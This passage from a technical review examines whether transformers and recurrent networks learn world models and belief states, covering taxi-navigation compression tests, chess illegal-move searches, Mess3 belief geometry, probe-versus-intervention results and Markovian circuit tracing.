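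The low compression score came from errors later in the rides. In all 146 pairs of histories, the activations showed the correct shared intersection after both histories, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues then kept the histories fixed and changed only the destination. Compression fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, although they could still read the correct intersection from the activations in 99.8% of cases. Like the model that can't count past five 1s, the taxi model represented the state correctly but got some of the continuations wrong.

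The transformer represents intersections as overlapping directions in its activations. Late in a ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Such situations make up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of rides between random pairs of intersections like those used to draw the map. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions, so confusing them often does no harm. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, so the weak signal accounts for only part of the shortfall.

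This is a strong objection to treating a low compression score as proof that a model has no map. It doesn't hold for the two models trained on shortest paths, because the same position edit usually worked for only 15% to 17% of their intersections and they almost never completed the detour test. A high compression score can also mislead. Early in training, one model scored 0.404 when only 1.8% of its rides were legal, because it made the same mistakes after both histories.

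Newer training methods have improved navigation more clearly than compression. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller models for six passes through the random-walk data instead of one. One version also learned to predict its own next hidden vector from the current vector and the next symbol, which encourages it to keep everything it needs in a single state. They reported compression of 0.65 for ordinary training and 0.71 for this method. Beckmann and colleagues measured these models again with the original test code:

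| Model | Legal rides | Detour rides that reach the destination | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original random-walk model | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Smaller model, longer training | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
| Same, also predicting its next hidden vector | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training models to predict several tokens at once increases compression. Teoh and colleagues found no gain, with a compression score of 0.64 compared with 0.65 for ordinary training.

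The scores also depend on the threshold ε for accepting a continuation. With ε = 0.1, the original random-walk model's compression was 0.16. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁶ raised compression to 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the model then accepted too many continuations. No threshold gave high scores on all the measures, but differences between very small probabilities may hardly affect the model's ordinary output.

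Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by checking only a chess model's top move. Like the counterexample searches for recurrent networks, their method looks for a legal history after which the model makes an illegal move. All 24 of their models made some illegal moves. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games against a copy of itself whose illegal moves were corrected. That rose to 67% against an opponent playing random legal moves and 97% against one that chose moves to provoke a mistake. The 97% rate shows how far the model is from having learned the rules, although the 17% rate is a better guide to how it behaves on games like its own.

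## Processes whose state can be known only as a probability

In the machines described so far, the start state and the input string determine the current state. A hidden Markov model also has a finite number of states, but it moves between them at random and emits symbols whose probabilities depend on the state. An observer sees only the symbols, so the most they can know is a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

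In the running example, an observer who misreads one bit in ten can know the modulo-3 machine's state only as a probability. If the bits are fair coin flips and the observer reads 11, the machine is in state 2 with probability 0.81, state 1 with probability 0.18 and state 0 with probability 0.01.

### Updating a belief

Take a process with two hidden states, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1, then emits "a" or "b". It emits "a" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B.

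To update the belief, the observer allows for a possible switch between states, multiplies each state's probability by that state's chance of emitting the observed symbol, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Symbol | Probability of A before the symbol | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of A afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First "a" | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
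| Second "a" | 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74 | 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 | 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 | 0.592 / 0.644 ≈ 0.92 |

In general, let η be the belief written as a row of probabilities. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. The new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the weights.

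A third "a" raises the probability of A to about 0.953 and a fourth to 0.962. Further a's bring it closer to 0.964 without reaching it. Each of these beliefs gives a slightly different probability for the next symbol, so no two of the histories are equivalent in the Myhill–Nerode sense, if we compare predictions instead of acceptance. Two hidden states are enough to generate the process, but no deterministic machine with finitely many states can predict it perfectly.

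*Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) traces this discovery to David Blackwell's work in the 1950s and describes it as the usual case for hidden Markov models. In one of its two-state examples, the possible beliefs form a Cantor set, the infinite set of points left after repeatedly removing the middle third of every interval. The exception is a process in which the current state and the emitted symbol always determine the next state, so an observer who knows the state never loses track of it. The modulo-3 machine is such a process when the observer reads every bit correctly.

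The old belief and the new symbol determine the next belief, so a perfect predictor works like a deterministic finite-state machine, but with infinitely many states.

### Belief states in a transformer's activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol represents these beliefs. Their main process, Mess3, is a three-state version of the example above. It stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and each state has its own most likely symbol, which it emits with probability 0.85. A belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol moves the belief toward one corner, and repeated updates produce a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

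They trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3, ran it on every possible sequence that fit its ten-symbol window, and calculated the correct belief after each symbol. They then used linear regression to predict the beliefs from the final layer's 64 activations. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

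In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so a network that represented only those probabilities would give the same result. In a second process, different beliefs can give the same next-symbol probabilities. This process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. An observer who knows the position in the cycle gives 0 and 1 equal chances before each random bit, but has different expectations about later symbols at the two positions. The process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs. Distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs closely matched distances between the beliefs themselves (R² = 0.95), and matched differences in next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all layers.

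Teoh and colleagues point out that ordinary next-symbol training doesn't force a transformer to store a complete belief state in one vector, because attention can read earlier positions. They prove that a vector must be a belief state if it gives the correct next-symbol probabilities and, together with the next symbol, determines the next vector. These conditions closely resemble the output and update conditions for a faithful finite machine.

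### A near-perfect probe with no effect

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested whether the transformer performs Bayesian updating. They also didn't intervene on the directions their regression found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did so in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using the same trained Mess3 network. They changed its activations to represent a new belief and compared its output with the correct prediction for that belief.

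| How they chose the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error after changing the belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for directions that change the output correctly | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary regression read the beliefs best, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

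covariance with the belief / (variance of the activations + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to 0, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance. One such direction accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight in the Mess3 probe. Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which prevents this. Testing on new data didn't reveal the problem, because the ordinary probe was still the more accurate of the two on held-out sequences.

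The other two methods could steer the network, so it does use something close to the belief. But their pictures of the triangle were visibly distorted, so the sharpest image of the fractal is not the best picture of what the network uses. In Mess3, beliefs and next-symbol probabilities determine each other, so successful steering can't show which of the two the network represents.

### Adding up evidence in parallel

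A transformer could compute a belief, like the state of a finite machine, without updating the previous one. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. They found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with smaller corrections for more distant symbols.

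In the two-state example, a new "a" would add 0.3 to the starting probability of 0.5, and an "a" one step older would add 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. After two a's, the total is 1.04, which can't be a probability. The correct value is 0.92, which depends on considering the symbols together. The Mess3 transformers reached the belief by combining all the symbols at once. Their activations after attention formed a different fractal from the true one, and the feedforward layer turned it into something close to the correct pattern.

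In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) also found the belief geometry in recurrent networks, including LSTMs, so it isn't specific to transformers. Some of the processes they studied have no finite hidden Markov model but can be described compactly using the mathematics of quantum states. The networks represented the points of that description, even though they run on ordinary computers. Untrained networks fitted the patterns poorly.

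The number of dimensions in a full belief also grows quickly with the number of processes running at once. Five independent three-state processes have 243 joint states, so the joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, but tracking five separate beliefs takes only ten. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on five processes that each needed two dimensions, with their outputs at each step combined into a single symbol. The transformer's activations came to vary in about ten dimensions.

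### Language models given an unfamiliar process

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had to infer both the process and its current state, and their predictions usually settled after 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed. For two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could provide.

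They also wrote different beliefs into the activations at the last ten positions. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the output moved toward the correct prediction for the new belief. To make these edits, they fitted a map from beliefs to activations, which doesn't inflate directions with little variance as an ordinary probe can. They couldn't establish whether the extra information about the belief affects predictions beyond the next letter.

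Dai, Gao and colleagues (*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, 2026) interpret similar evidence differently. They too could read the correct belief from a language model's activations. But in a slowly changing process with noisy symbols, the model's predictions most closely matched a simple predictor that weighs only the last few symbols. Editing the activations to match that predictor also worked better than editing them to match either of the two alternatives they tested. They conclude that language models approximate the belief from a limited window of recent symbols instead of updating it step by step. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe read the belief well, but even replacing the whole activation at one position didn't change the prediction as expected.

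The two accounts are hard to separate because older symbols have less and less effect on the belief. Suppose an observer of the two-state process sees "abababab". The probability that the process is now in A is 0.37 if it is known to have begun in A and 0.27 if it is known to have begun in B. After 20 alternating symbols, the difference is below 0.01. A long enough window of recent symbols therefore gives nearly the same answers as the full belief. Balcells and colleagues' results could be explained by such a window, since their main model typically predicted only as accurately as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters.

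### Recurrent networks that switch states using noise

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, studied networks that generate such processes instead of predicting them. They fed random noise into simple recurrent networks and trained them to produce outputs with the same statistics as hidden Markov models with two to five states. Without noise, every network they analysed settled at a single point, although one might expect a separate stable point for each hidden state, with noise occasionally pushing the network from one to another.

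With noise, the hidden vector moved around a closed loop. In the network trained on a two-state process, the loop had two slow regions, each of which favoured a different output. The vector drifted in one region until noise carried it into a small "kick-zone", and then moved quickly and almost deterministically to the other region. A separate group of three neurons triggered the move in each direction. The vector stayed in its current region when Torre and colleagues silenced these neurons, and overshot the other region when they doubled the neurons' activity.

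For processes whose states form a chain, adding states didn't add slow regions. The networks instead represented the finer differences in output by changing how the output step reads the loop. Counting clusters in the five-state network would therefore give the wrong number of hidden states.

The networks may not fully match the original processes. In a hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state does not depend on how long the process has been in it, but Torre and colleagues describe the networks' switching as nearly periodic. Three of their four measures compare only single outputs or neighbouring pairs, so they could miss this difference. The processes were also simple, with symmetric transitions and at most three outputs.

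A system with a continuous state can thus generate or track a discrete process. This is often unavoidable in prediction, because the correct belief about the process's state can take infinitely many values. Generation needed only a finite set of states, but training produced a continuous solution anyway. A network trained on data from a four-state process therefore doesn't necessarily have four states itself.

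### Markovian Circuit Tracing

It may still be useful to divide a network's continuous state into a few regions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, first posted in May 2026 and since revised with new experiments) tested when this works. The main experiments all used a process with four hidden states, six symbols and the same transition probabilities, and varied only how much the symbols reveal about the state. In the easy version, three of the states each emit one symbol at least 72% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time.

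X trained five two-layer transformers on each of the three versions, 15 in all, and stopped training when a model's loss came within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible predictor's. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.) The analysis then went as follows:

1. Record the activations after the second layer on a new set of sequences.
2. Use k-means on 60% of these sequences to form four clusters.
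3. Match each cluster to a hidden state, using the true states.
4. Assign the activations from untouched sequences to the clusters, and count the transitions between them.
5. Compare the resulting transition probabilities with the true ones.

The error for each state i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over next states j of Tᵢⱼ ln(Tᵢⱼ / T̂ᵢⱼ), where T is the true table and T̂ is the recovered one. X averaged this error over the four states. A perfect table scores 0, and a table that makes every next state equally likely scores about 0.367.

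| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

On the easy version, an untrained transformer did almost as well as the trained one. The result is therefore weak evidence that the transformer learned the process's states, although it looks like the best evidence when only the first and last columns are compared. The easy version's symbols nearly identify the state, and even random weights turn different recent symbols into different activations, much as in untrained recurrent networks, so the clusters follow the hidden states without any learning. Shuffling the labels destroys their order in time, so comparing against shuffled labels can show that the clusters contain some temporal structure, but not that training created it.

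The medium version provides better evidence of learning. Training lowered the error for all five random seeds, by 0.049 on average. But X's probes for the belief state did about as well on untrained activations as on trained ones, and a probe given only the last four symbols matched or beat both.

X also intervened on the activations. In the swap test, X replaced an activation with one from another sequence, either from the same cluster or a different one. In state forcing, X replaced the activation with a cluster's average and compared the output with the true symbol probabilities for the corresponding state. The swap columns show how much the output changed, and the forcing columns show the remaining error.

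| Version | Swap, same cluster | Swap, different cluster | No forcing | Correct state forced | Wrong state forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

In the easy and medium versions, the clusters clearly group activations that lead to similar predictions. But these interventions come after the last layer, where only the output step remains, so a swap replaces one next-symbol prediction with another. The interventions therefore can't show that the transformer uses the state to compute later states.

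Another test measured how well earlier clusters predict the next one. In the easy version, knowing the current cluster improved the prediction by 0.104 nats, and knowing the one before it added another 0.011. If the clusters behaved exactly like the states of a Markov process, the earlier cluster would add nothing. The clusters are therefore a useful approximation that leaves out some of the history.

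X suggests that in the hard version, the transformer may represent its predictions smoothly, without four reusable regions. A simpler explanation is that the transformers trained on this version may not have learned to track the process at all. By my calculation from the published probabilities, even perfect knowledge of the hidden state would improve predictions by slightly less than 0.02 nats over using the symbols' overall frequencies, so a model that ignored the history could have met the rule for stopping training.

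A second set of transition probabilities gave the same decline from easy to hard, but the study covers only small transformers on artificial four-state processes, with five seeds per version. X added the untrained transition control after the main experiment. X also gave the clustering program the correct number of states and used the true states to name the clusters. Nobody has this information for a language model trained on ordinary text.
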